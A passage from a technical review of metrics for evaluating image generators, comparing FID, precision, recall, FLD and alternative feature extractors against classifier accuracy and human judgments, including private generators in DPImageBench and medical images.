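| Camelyon | 27.8 → 20.3 | 1.69 → 1.72 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 82.9 → 84.3 |

FID and accuracy improve on every dataset, but precision falls on CelebA and falls by a wide margin on CIFAR-10. Gong and colleagues conclude that FETA-Pro's images are more realistic, diverse and novel, but precision does not support the claim about realism for CIFAR-10 at this budget. Precision does support it at ε = 1, rising from 0.57 to 0.65 while FID falls from 139.8 to 120.4.

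The two papers also report different FIDs for DP-FETA on CIFAR-10, 114.0 in DPImageBench and 95.3 in the FETA-Pro paper, although they give the same Inception Score and precision. With the lower FID, DP-FETA would move ahead of DPDM, and FID and FLD would rank all thirteen generators in the same order.

Precision and recall also produce odd rankings for generators unrelated to privacy. Vashist and colleagues scored recent ImageNet generators using DINOv2 features and balls reaching only to the nearest neighbour (*k* = 1). BigGAN had a precision of 0.12, against 0.11 for Drifting-B and 0.13 for Drifting-L, two newer generators that did considerably better on every other measure. A one-step version of the generator IMM had higher recall than the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 running 250 steps (0.38 against 0.35), but was worse on every other measure.

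IMM's recall was highest with two steps, where it exceeded that of every other model in the comparison, and fell as steps were added, even though more steps usually improve the images. Vashist and colleagues conclude that precision and recall are unsuitable for ranking models, partly because these scores contradict the others. That disagreement is weak evidence on its own, since a measure of diversity may legitimately differ from a measure of overall distance. The IMM result is stronger evidence because Vashist and colleagues' own measure of coverage improved with every increase in steps. However, they propose that measure as a replacement for recall, so they are not neutral judges of it.

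### Agreement within groups of similar quality

Two scores can have a high rank correlation even if they do not agree at all on the order of the best generators. On CIFAR-10, the six generators that benefit from ImageNet have FIDs between 9.2 and 47.4, while the other seven have FIDs of at least 110.1. The same six also rank highest on recall, FLD and the Inception Score.

That split alone produces a high correlation. The top six ranks average 3.5 and the bottom seven average 10, which are 3.5 and 3 places from the overall average of 7. The squared distances of all thirteen ranks from 7 add up to 182. If two scores agreed on the split and were otherwise unrelated, their average correlation would be

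(6 × 3.5² + 7 × 3²) / 182 = 0.75

Calculating the correlation with FID separately within each group gives a different picture of CIFAR-10:

| Score | All thirteen | Six with ImageNet | Seven without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Precision | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| FLD | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Recall correlates highly with FID because it separates the better generators from the weaker ones and ranks the weaker ones in a similar order. Among the six better generators, recall is unrelated to FID. PE has the best FID but ranks fifth of the six on recall, and DP-LDM (SD) has the best recall but ranks fourth on FID.

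Unlike recall, precision agrees with FID fairly well within both groups but less well overall. The overall correlation drops to 0.52 because DP-GAN, DP-FETA and DPDM have very high precision for their FID. The groups contain only six and seven generators, so the exact values within them could easily change with new runs. But the reversal for recall is too large to ignore, especially since anyone choosing a generator would choose among the leaders.

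PrivImage, DP-FETA, PDP-Diffusion and DPDM are well ahead of the other methods on MNIST by FID, precision and FLD. Two scores that agreed only on which four methods were best would have an average correlation of 0.64. Within this group, the correlation with FID is 0 for precision, 0.4 for the Inception Score, 0.6 for FLD and 0.8 for recall. The four methods' values are also close, with FIDs from 2.3 to 4.4 and precision from 0.61 to 0.66.

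Some of these swaps, however, are systematic. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and Camelyon, DP-FETA has higher precision than PrivImage and PDP-Diffusion, but PrivImage has the highest recall, followed by PDP-Diffusion and then DP-FETA. The order by FID varies between datasets, with PrivImage best on MNIST and FashionMNIST and PDP-Diffusion best on Camelyon. DP-FETA ranks second by FID on MNIST, where its recall is close to that of the other two (0.77 against 0.82 and 0.83), and third on FashionMNIST, where its recall is much lower (0.43 against 0.71 and 0.72).

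### How the reference set affects FID

In their May 2026 experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Lee and Pak found that FID tracked precision on two sets of faces and recall on three sets with more varied images. They described each of their six reference sets by two properties of its Inception-v3 features.

Density measures how close together the images lie. Lee and Pak find each image's distance to its 80th-nearest neighbour, take the negative logarithm and average the results. Their values correspond to a typical distance of 10.6 for the faces of CelebA-HQ and 16.4 for the varied photographs of Flickr30K.

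Effective rank measures over how many directions the features spread. If **σ** lists the singular values of the centred feature matrix, which describe the spread along perpendicular directions, and *p*ₖ is the share of the *k*-th value in their sum, then

effective rank = exp( −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ )

Features that spread equally over 100 directions and not at all over the rest have an effective rank of 100.

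For each reference set, Lee and Pak then fitted a straight line between FID and precision, and another between FID and recall. R² is the share of the variation in FID that the line accounts for:

| Reference set | Typical distance to 80th neighbour | Effective rank | R² with precision | R² with recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 10.6 | 1,220 | 0.951 | 0.001 |
| FFHQ | 11.9 | 1,243 | 0.989 | 0.672 |
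| COCO | 14.4 | 1,337 | 0.676 | 0.833 |
| ImageNet | 14.6 | 1,431 | 0.690 | 0.949 |
| MJHQ-30K | 15.5 | 1,341 | 0.734 | 0.025 |
| Flickr30K | 16.4 | 1,341 | 0.314 | 0.850 |

MJHQ-30K is an exception, because FID tracked precision there and had almost no relation to recall. Lee and Pak class the dataset as varied, or dispersed, and measured by density it is more dispersed than COCO or ImageNet.

They offer a simple model of why the reference set matters. Suppose the real features vary with variance 1 along *r* of *D* directions and not at all along the others, and a generator adds noise of variance λ² in every direction. The Fréchet distance is then

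*D*λ² + 2*r*(1 − √(1 + λ²)) ≈ (*D* − *r*)λ²

for small λ. Noise along a direction in which the real images already vary hardly changes the spread, so it costs almost nothing. Along an unused direction, it counts in full. With 2,048 features and λ = 0.1, the distance is about 8.1 for *r* = 1,243, the effective rank of FFHQ, but only 6.2 for ImageNet's 1,431. The same loss of quality therefore has less effect on FID when the reference set is varied. As Lee and Pak acknowledge, the model explains only the size of the response and not why FID sometimes gets worse as images improve.

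The R² values need some caution because each comes from eight step counts of a single generator. Any two quantities that change steadily as the steps increase will have a high R², even if neither influences the other. R² also doesn't show direction, so the 0.676 for COCO could mean that FID gets worse as precision improves. Lee and Pak add that Stable Diffusion may be better at some kinds of picture than others, which would look like an effect of the reference set. They found that the relation between step count and score still varied by dataset when they used DINOv2 features or replaced FID with KID, so Inception-v3 and the Gaussian formula don't fully explain the variation.

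DPImageBench is loosely consistent with Lee and Pak's finding. FID agrees more with precision than with recall on MNIST (0.92 against 0.80) and Camelyon (0.81 against 0.73), where the images are all of one kind. On the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, it agrees more with recall (0.89 against 0.52), though among the six leading generators it agrees more with precision. These correlations compare different generators, whereas Lee and Pak compared settings of a single generator.

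### Comparison with classifier accuracy

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the synthetic images are useful. They trained classifiers on the images and their labels, chose the best version of each classifier by a noisy count of its correct answers on a separate set of real images, and measured its accuracy on the real test set. This accuracy is a check separate from the five scores, but it measures usefulness rather than fidelity, since a classifier can still learn to recognize a seven from blurred images.

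The five scores have these rank correlations with accuracy:

| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Inception Score | −0.45 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| FLD | 0.68 | 0.91 |

On MNIST, generators with higher Inception Scores tend to produce less useful images. PE is the extreme case, with the second-highest Inception Score but an accuracy of 32.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

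FID correlates only moderately with classifier accuracy on MNIST, largely because of DP-LDM and DP-LoRA. Their FIDs are 99.1 and 95.4 and their precision is zero to two decimal places, yet classifiers trained on their images reach 95.5% and 97.1% accuracy. Gong and colleagues suggest that the images keep the shapes that distinguish one digit from another but lack realistic texture and fine detail. Image size also affects the scores, and both FIDs fall to between 12 and 14 when the digits are 32×32 pixels instead of 28×28. Substituting those values raises the correlation from 0.65 to 0.93, although the other eleven FIDs are still for 28×28 images.

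On EuroSAT, a much better FID did not bring much better classifier accuracy. Pretraining the diffusion model DPDM on ImageNet cut its FID from 168.8 to 24.2 but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, to 73.8%. PE had a far better FID than DPDM without pretraining (48.1 against 168.8) but about half the accuracy (36.8% against 72.8%). Precision matched the classifier results better in this second comparison, at 0.08 for PE and 0.61 for DPDM.

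FID and FLD, which agree so closely overall, part company over PE and DP-GAN on CelebA:

| Generator | FID | Precision | Recall | FLD | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE | 22.0 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 5.1 | 74.2 |
| DP-GAN | 31.7 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 3.9 | 89.2 |

PE scores better on FID and recall, and DP-GAN scores better on precision, FLD and accuracy. The classifier's task on CelebA is to tell men from women, so convincing faces may matter more than varied ones. DP-GAN's recall of 0.05 could matter more for a task that depended on rare kinds of face.

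## How the feature extractor changes the ranking

In DPImageBench, FID, precision and recall all use features from Inception-v3, so they can agree even when they share an error. Scoring the same images with a different extractor can reveal that error. When another network replaces Inception-v3 in the FID formula, researchers usually call the result a Fréchet distance (FD) and add the network's name.

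### The same images with two extractors

Jiralerspong and colleagues scored the same synthetic images once with Inception-v3 features and once with DINOv2 features. These are the results for six ImageNet generators, with ranks in brackets:

| Generator | Type | FID (Inception-v3) | FD (DINOv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.51 (1) | 150.3 (4) |
| DiT-XL-2 | Diffusion | 2.53 (2) | 62.4 (1) |
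| GigaGAN | GAN | 3.83 (3) | 156.4 (5) |
| LDM | Diffusion on compressed images | 3.95 (4) | 82.4 (2) |
| Mask-GIT | Transformer | 5.36 (5) | 144.2 (3) |
| RQ-Transformer | Transformer | 9.41 (6) | 213.0 (6) |

StyleGAN-XL drops from first place to fourth when DINOv2 replaces Inception-v3. Its lead over DiT-XL-2 with Inception-v3 is only 0.02, which could easily be due to chance, so its first place means little. But with DINOv2, its distance is more than twice that of DiT-XL-2.

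On the FFHQ face dataset, replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 moves LDM from seventh to third among nine generators and Projected-GAN from fifth to eighth.

The two tables also contain FLD, precision and recall. Below are the rank correlations between the Inception-v3 and DINOv2 versions of each score, calculated from the published values:

| Score | CIFAR-10 (8 generators) | FFHQ (9) | ImageNet (6) |
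|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| FLD | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Precision | −0.28 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

With so few generators, one large move can change a coefficient considerably. Still, no score keeps its order on all three datasets.

The negative value for precision comes largely from ACGAN-Mod, an old GAN. Its precision on CIFAR-10 is the lowest of the eight with Inception-v3 (0.49) and the highest with DINOv2 (0.76). Jiralerspong and colleagues found that all but its best images looked implausible, so the ranking with DINOv2, the newer extractor, is less accurate here. ACGAN-Mod's recall with DINOv2 is 0.00. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed's spheres also produce high precision with no recall when the synthetic points lie inside the real ones, and something similar may be happening here.

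### Agreement with human judges

Stein and colleagues compared automatic scores with their large study of human judges to find out which extractor gives the better ranking. The 41 generators covered four datasets: 13 for CIFAR-10, 11 for ImageNet, 9 for FFHQ and 8 for LSUN-Bedroom. The researchers drew 100,000 images from each generator and calculated 17 scores using nine feature extractors. They measured each generator's realism by its human error rate, the share of the judges' answers that were wrong.

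People found images from diffusion models the hardest to tell from real ones on every dataset except FFHQ, where diffusion models and GANs were about equal. FID often ranked the GANs higher. Except on CIFAR-10, no common score calculated with Inception-v3 correlated strongly with human error in telling generated images from real ones. The Fréchet distance matched human judgments much better when it used DINOv2, CLIP or MAE (a network that learned by filling in hidden parts of images).

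*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* gives correlations for the same human data. They are Pearson correlations, which use the values themselves instead of the ranks. A good generator has a low distance and a high human error rate, so the ideal value is −1:

| Dataset | Inception-v3 | DINOv2 | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.96 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| ImageNet | 0.37 | −0.76 | 0.52 |
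| LSUN-Bedroom | −0.11 | −0.94 | −0.54 |
| FFHQ | −0.59 | −0.50 | 0.19 |

On ImageNet, generators with better FIDs tended to fool people less often. Replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 as the feature extractor reverses this relationship, and it also makes a large difference on bedroom images. On FFHQ, DINOv2 does no better than Inception-v3, and neither correlation is statistically significant. Training without labels is not enough to make a good extractor, since SimCLRv2 was trained without them, like DINOv2, yet agrees poorly with human judgments on most datasets.

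The high correlations on CIFAR-10 are weaker evidence than they look. The generators there range from early GANs to recent diffusion models, so a score can correlate highly just by separating the old models from the new ones.

The same source reports correlations with human error for the other scores. Replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 raises the correlation for precision, ideally +1, from 0.17 to 0.74 on ImageNet but lowers it from 0.86 to −0.71 on CIFAR-10. This confirms that DINOv2 precision is misleading on CIFAR-10. Stein and colleagues likewise found that precision did not reliably correlate with human error, even for extractors whose Fréchet distance did, and they prefer the Fréchet distance for measuring fidelity. An earlier version of FLD, in which higher was better, had a correlation of 0.84 on ImageNet with DINOv2 but only 0.01 with Inception-v3.

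### Other explanations for the disagreement

FID also measures diversity, which people judging single images cannot see. A worse FID would therefore be justified if diffusion models made realistic but repetitive images. Stein and colleagues checked this by calculating the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of image a set contains, within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN's diversity was much further from that of the training data than most diffusion models' was, but GigaGAN had the better FID. A lack of diversity therefore does not explain the diffusion models' worse FID scores.

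Stein and colleagues also found that people were no more likely to call a real photograph fake when it was rare, based on judgements from about 13 people per photograph. A bias against unusual images would have penalised varied generators.

A third possibility is that the generators DINOv2 favours had memorised their training images. The researchers found many exact copies on CIFAR-10, but no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on the other three datasets. Fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL-2's ImageNet images closely reproduced the content of a training image.

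The DINOv2 distance is also sensitive to diversity. With strong guidance, DiT's images fooled more people but became more alike within each class, and their DINOv2 distance got worse. It was still very good, so the distance depends more on fidelity than on diversity.

### How ImageNet's classes influence FID

Inception-v3's 2,048 features feed directly into its classifier, so they contain mostly what the network needs to tell apart ImageNet's 1,000 classes, none of which is for people or faces. Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of FFHQ images most influenced FID and found that they were typically outside the face. In bedroom images, the influence came from the single object that matched the network's predicted class. ConvNeXt, a more modern classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes, showed the same narrow focus.

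This suggests a way to improve FID without improving any image. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues counted how often each class was Inception-v3's top prediction for the real images. They then went through a generator's output and kept an image only if its predicted class had not yet reached that count. The selected set matched the real one in its class counts, although the generator was unchanged.

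A simplified example with one feature shows why this works. Suppose the feature is 1 for images with a bow tie and 0 for those without, and bow ties appear in 30% of the real faces and 20% of the synthetic ones. The means differ by 0.1 and the standard deviations by about 0.06, so the Fréchet distance is about 0.013. In a set of 1,000 synthetic faces, 200 have bow ties. Discarding 333 of the other 800 raises the share with bow ties to about 30% and reduces the distance to practically zero, but the remaining faces look no better than before.

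Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that matching the predicted classes lowered FID. The distance fell much less when the feature extractor was CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions and was not trained on ImageNet. They concluded that the improvement depended on how closely an extractor was tied to ImageNet and did not reflect a clear gain in quality.

Yang, Yang and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023), repeated the test with twelve extractors on faces from StyleGAN2. Selecting images by Inception-v3's predictions lowered the distance for four of them:

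| Extractor | Random images | Selected images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2.81 | 2.65 | −5.7% |
| ResMLP | 99.11 | 95.36 | −3.8% |
| Swin Transformer | 142.87 | 140.01 | −2.0% |
| DeiT | 437.80 | 430.81 | −1.6% |

The other eight, including two versions of CLIP, barely changed or got slightly worse. Yang, Yang and colleagues excluded the four affected extractors as unreliable. But the test is easier to pass for networks that classify images differently from Inception-v3. ConvNeXt passed, although Stein and colleagues found that it had the same narrow focus. Selecting images by ConvNeXt's own predictions might well have lowered its distance too.

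Class counts can also affect a comparison when nobody selects images on purpose. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) compares the diffusion model DDPM with StyleSwin, a GAN, and treats StyleSwin's images as better. On the CelebA-HQ faces, however, DDPM had the better FID, and the distribution of its predicted classes was closer to that of the real photographs. On photographs of churches, where the two generators' class counts were more alike, StyleSwin had the better FID. The error on CelebA-HQ helped the diffusion model, so Inception-v3 biases FID towards whichever generator better matches the real photographs' class counts, which is not always the GAN.

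The proposed remedy replaces the network with wavelets, a fixed mathematical method for splitting an image into coarse and fine detail. Wavelets have no classes for images to match, but they also contain no learned information about what a face or a church looks like.

### Changing the distance as well

Jayasumana and colleagues replaced both parts of FID. Their CMMD uses CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, compared with about one million for Inception-v3. In place of the Fréchet distance it uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarities between pairs of images. The similarity of two feature vectors is

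k(**x**, **y**) = exp( −‖**x** − **y**‖² / 2σ² )

This is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. If **x** and **x**′ are two real images and **y** and **y**′ two synthetic ones, then

MMD² = E[k(**x**, **x**′)] + E[k(**y**, **y**′)] − 2E[k(**x**, **y**)]

where E again stands for an average. When both sets come from the same distribution, a real and a synthetic image are as similar on average as two images from the same set, and the result is zero. The formula assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions. Jayasumana and colleagues set σ to 10 and multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read. In their comparison of two versions of Muse, CMMD was 0.721 for the version that raters preferred and 0.951 for the other, whereas FID had favoured the other.

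The 2026 saliency study helps to separate the effect of the features from that of the distance, because it also combines MMD with DINOv2. These are the correlations with human error, where −1 is again ideal:

| Dataset | FD with DINOv2 | MMD with DINOv2 | CMMD (MMD with CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.98 | −0.93 | −0.96 |
| ImageNet | −0.76 | −0.46 | −0.67 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | −0.94 | −0.95 | −0.98 |
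| FFHQ | −0.50 | −0.79 | −0.20 |

Using MMD instead of the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 helps on faces and hurts on ImageNet. Using CLIP instead of DINOv2 with MMD hurts on faces and helps on ImageNet. No combination is best everywhere. Stein and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance and a related kernel distance produced essentially the same rankings with the same extractor, so the features probably matter more in general. The results on FFHQ show that the distance can matter too.

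*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* proposes replacing the general-purpose extractor with a small classifier, trained separately for each generator to tell its images from real ones. The score combines the classifier's accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels influence its decisions. It correlates significantly with human error on all four datasets, from −0.69 on ImageNet to −0.96 on bedrooms. Its correlation on faces (−0.90) is much stronger than that of the DINOv2 distance, but it is weaker on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Because the method requires training a new network for every generator, Ristori and colleagues consider it too resource-intensive for routine checks during development.

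### Generators that beat real photographs

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, measured against the training set. Many recent ImageNet generators score about 1.5 or less, which is better than the real photographs' score, although people can still tell the generated images from real ones.

The researchers went further and trained generators to minimise FID directly. This had seemed impractical because a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, far more than a network can process in one training step. They kept running averages of the feature means and covariances over many steps and adjusted the network only through the latest batch. The best FID was 0.72, lower than the 0.85 that Vashist and colleagues measured for 50,000 real training images.

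They applied the same method to other extractors, starting each time from a generator called pMF-B. To compare the results, they divided each Fréchet distance by the distance for real validation images:

FDr = FD(synthetic, training) / FD(validation, training)

Real validation images therefore score exactly 1 with every extractor, and a value of 2 means twice their distance from the training set. Averaging this ratio over six extractors gives FDr⁶. Each row below shows one version of the generator:

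| Trained to minimise distance in | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
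| SigLIP | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |

SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from images paired with text. The version trained on Inception-v3 is less than half as far from the training set as real photographs are when the distance is measured with Inception-v3 features, but 26 times as far when it is measured with SigLIP features. The version trained on SigLIP has a much worse FID (7.71, against 0.81), but Yang, Geng and colleagues thought its objects had better structure.

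The ratio makes different extractors comparable, but it does not give them equal influence on the average. For the version trained on Inception-v3, SigLIP and CLIP together account for 73% of FDr⁶. If the Inception-v3 ratio fell to zero, the average would drop by only 0.08. The version trained on SigLIP has a better average than the version trained on ConvNeXt, even though it is worse than the original generator with two of the six extractors and the ConvNeXt version is better with all six. Averaging the ranks instead would make each extractor count equally.

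A generator can also be trained on the extractors later used to evaluate it. The researchers' preferred version minimises the distance in three of the six extractors used in FDr⁶ (SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE) and reaches an FDr⁶ of 4.20. CLIP provides a fairer test because it was not used in training, and its ratio also fell, from 23.30 to 9.81.

Larger generators trained in this way reached an FDr⁶ of 1.89. In direct comparisons, people preferred the trained versions to the originals but still preferred real photographs to the best of them. This result agrees with FDr⁶ and contradicts FID. Yang, Geng and colleagues describe FDr⁶ as a more robust automatic score than FID but not a replacement for human judges, because it depends on the choice of extractors and still compares only means and covariances.

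In 2023, Yang, Yang and colleagues had already recommended using a group of six extractors, because networks of different designs focused on different parts of an image. Their group included SwAV, which Stein and colleagues found to agree relatively poorly with human judges. Averaging across extractors reduces the influence of one bad extractor, but someone still has to choose which ones to include.

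### Specialist extractors for medical images

The evidence is mixed on whether a network trained on medical images is a better feature extractor for evaluating medical image generators than Inception-v3, which was trained on everyday photographs.

*HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) compared Inception-v3 with five networks trained on microscope images of tissue. It first measured the Fréchet distance between two sets of 25,000 image tiles from the same collection of breast tissue, which should be nearly the same with every network. The distances ranged from 5.9 with Phikon-v2 to 175.2 with Virchow2, about thirty times as large, though both networks were trained on tissue. The number of features did not explain which networks gave larger distances. A distance of 20 could therefore be good or bad, depending on the extractor.

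Bhat and colleagues correct for this by dividing each distance by a baseline, the distance between two halves of the real collection, using equal numbers of images throughout. FDr is similar but uses a validation set in place of the second half. When they measured the distance between their own collection and a public one, the correction reduced the standard deviation across the six extractors from 99% of the mean to 42%. Three extractors, including Inception-v3, still put the distance at 16 to 17 times the baseline, while the other three put it at 7 to 8 times.

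They also used the corrected distance to compare two generators of tissue images. Lower is better:

| Extractor | PixCell-256 | CytoSyn |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.96 | 2.14 |
| Phikon-v2 | 2.97 | 2.89 |
| CONCH | 2.52 | 1.42 |
| UNI2-h | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Virchow2 | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1.59 | 1.44 |

CytoSyn ranks first under all five specialist networks, though only narrowly under Phikon-v2, while PixCell-256 ranks first under Inception-v3. The division is therefore between Inception-v3 and the specialists. Bhat and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a division between sensitive and insensitive extractors, but their own figures do not support this, since CytoSyn also ranks first under CONCH and Phikon-v2, which belong to the sensitive group with Inception-v3.

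This does not prove that the pathology models, Phikon-v2 and Virchow2, are right. Two pathologists ranked altered tissue images by their similarity to an original, and their order agreed almost equally well with Phikon-v2 (0.96), Virchow2 (0.96) and Inception-v3 (0.95). But the alterations were to staining, focus and compression, so the test did not settle which generator made the more realistic tissue.

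In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2023), Woodland and colleagues compared rankings of generators with expert judgments. They trained sixteen StyleGAN2 networks, covering four types of medical image and four ways of augmenting the training data, and ranked them with eleven extractors. Some extractors were trained on ImageNet and others on RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans. Experts tried to tell the synthetic images from real ones. The rankings from the ImageNet extractors were consistent with the experts' judgments, while those from the RadImageNet extractors were unstable and inconsistent with them. Only one extractor, a version of SwAV trained on ImageNet, produced distances that correlated significantly with the expert results. SwAV had done poorly on Stein and colleagues' natural images, so an extractor's performance on one kind of image is a weak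 guide to its performance on another.

One reason may be that a network trained to find disease learns to ignore whatever does not help with diagnosis, including flaws that make an image look artificial. The number and variety of training images probably matter too.

Some evidence does favour extractors suited to the type of scan. *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) reports that they worked best for training medical generators to minimise a Fréchet distance, as Yang, Geng and colleagues did with ImageNet. But an extractor that is useful for training a generator may not rank finished generators correctly.

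*Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) replaces neural network features with 464 hand-designed measurements of each scan's brightness and texture, which radiologists already use in diagnosis. It uses these measurements to calculate the Fréchet distance between sets of scans. The measurements are easier to interpret than a network's features, but they can detect only the kinds of difference their designers thought to include.

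### Local defects

Every extractor in these comparisons reduces an image to a single feature vector. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, argue that this discards small defects whichever network does it. Training for recognition teaches a network to give a cat the same label whether the picture is sharp or slightly smeared, so the features retain little about such flaws. Most networks then average their features over all positions in the image:

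φ(**x**) = (1/*HW*) Σᵢⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ(**x**)

where *f*ᵢⱼ is the feature vector at one position on a grid of *H* by *W*. Inception-v3's final grid is 8 by 8. If a feature equals 1 at all 64 positions and a smudge changes it to 0 at one of them, the average falls only to 0.98. A person might notice nothing but the smudge.

Jia and colleagues instead use a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, which has to keep more visible detail. It turns each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096. Their distance compares how often each code, and each pair of neighbouring codes, appears in real and synthetic images. On HPDv3, a collection of human preferences, they ranked nine text-to-image generators and a set of real images. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.87 for their distance, 0.78 for the Fréchet distance with DINOv2, 0.65 for FID and 0.53 for CMMD.

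They report a similar advantage on a second benchmark, AGIQA, but the reported correlations do not match those calculated from the scores in the same table. For example, they report a correlation of 0.77 for FID, but the scores give 0.26.

The HPDv3 result is encouraging for the new distance, but it does not show that averaging over positions was the problem, because the network's training and the method of comparing image sets also changed. DINOv2 also reduces each image to one vector, yet its distance agreed closely with human judges on bedrooms, possibly because small defects often accompany larger ones that the vector does capture. Small defects should matter more when generators are otherwise nearly equal.

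Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FID*, looked for such defects in synthetic faces. They saved 24 versions of one GAN during training, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68, and took 30 faces from each. Twenty participants saw each of these 720 faces and 720 real photographs for about a third of a second and judged whether it was real or fake. On average, faces from versions with a lower FID looked more real. This test favours FID, because the researchers kept a version only if its FID had improved. Any score that improves steadily with training would therefore also have done well.

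Nierula and colleagues examined faces on which FID and the participants disagreed, and noticed problems with glasses and skin texture. Badly drawn glasses made faces from low-FID versions look fake, while convincing glasses made some faces from high-FID versions look real. They interpret this as a sign that Inception-v3's features miss these details. But FID describes a whole set, so all 30 faces from one version share the same value, and an unusually good or bad face will disagree with it whichever extractor is used. A direct test would add the same faulty glasses to a whole set of faces and measure how much the distance changes under each network.

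## Why Inception-based scores suit small and grayscale images poorly

An MNIST digit is a 28×28 grid of brightness values, while Inception-v3 is designed for colour photographs of 299×299 pixels. Software has to convert each digit to this format before calculating any Inception-based score, and the details of the conversion can change the score even when the digits stay the same.

### One digit in the pipeline

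The digit starts as 784 numbers. The software copies its single channel three times, so that red, green and blue are equal at every pixel. This adds no information and leaves part of the network with nothing to do. A filter in the first layer multiplies each colour by its own weight and adds the results. For a pixel of brightness *x* in all three channels, that gives

*w*ᵣ*x* + *w*ᵍ*x* + *w*ᵇ*x* = (*w*ᵣ + *w*ᵍ + *w*ᵇ)*x*

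A filter that detects red against green might have the weights 1, −1 and 0 for the red, green and blue channels. It responds to a red apple among green leaves, but it gives the same response to every grayscale image, because the three channels are equal and the weights add up to zero.

The software then enlarges the digit by a factor of 10.7 in each direction. The result has 89,401 pixels, of which at most 0.9% could come from the original 784. The software interpolates the rest, calculating them from nearby original pixels. The edge between a black pixel and a white one becomes a ramp of about ten greys, and a stroke three pixels wide becomes a soft band more than 30 pixels wide.

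Photographs at this size contain sharp edges and fine texture, which the first layers of Inception-v3 learned to detect. Its first filters cover 3×3 pixels. Enlarging an MNIST digit makes each original pixel more than three times as wide as one of these filters, so the filters mostly cover flat areas and gradual changes in brightness. The later layers learned to distinguish ImageNet's classes, which did not require detecting whether a loop is closed or a stroke is crooked.

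CIFAR-10 images are in colour, so their channels don't need to be copied, but the images still have to be enlarged more than ninefold in each direction. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PDP-Diffusion, warns that the network then picks up artefacts of the enlargement. It adds that digits vary in different ways from natural images, which makes the scores even less informative.

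Real and synthetic images normally go through the same conversion, which cancels out many of its effects. Problems arise when the conversion hides a difference between the two sets or affects them differently.

### MNIST at 28 and 32 pixels

In DPImageBench, DP-LDM and DP-LoRA have FIDs of 99.1 and 95.4 on MNIST, although classifiers trained on their synthetic digits reach 95.5% and 97.1% accuracy. The original papers on both methods reported much lower FIDs, but they resized the digits to 32×32 pixels. When Gong and colleagues did the same, the FIDs fell to 13.4 and 12.1.

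The lack of realistic texture, colour and detail that Gong and colleagues blame can't fully explain the bad FIDs. MNIST has no colours and hardly any texture, and enlarging a digit by four pixels in each direction adds no detail.

A change in scoring alone is also unlikely to explain a drop of more than 80 points. Enlarging the already generated images and the real digits to 32×32 on the way to 299×299 would have made both sets slightly smoother, and the distance between them should have stayed roughly the same. The size of the drop suggests that the generators work badly at 28×28, or that their output went through a step that the real digits did not.

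The benchmark's other results suggest that the problem lies in the autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images in both generators. DP-LDM (SD) is the same method without an autoencoder, and its FID at 28×28 is only 18.7. The autoencoder learned from ImageNet photographs, and the later training on digits did not adjust it. Image size may also be a problem, because networks with the settings that Gong and colleagues list would normally halve the image three times. This works for 32 pixels (16, 8, 4) but not for 28 (14, 7, 3.5), so the software would have to pad or resize the digits somewhere.

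DP-LDM and DP-LoRA also have identical Inception Score, precision, recall and FLD on MNIST, though not on FashionMNIST. Either the two methods share a fault that hides every difference between them in these scores, or someone copied a table row by mistake.

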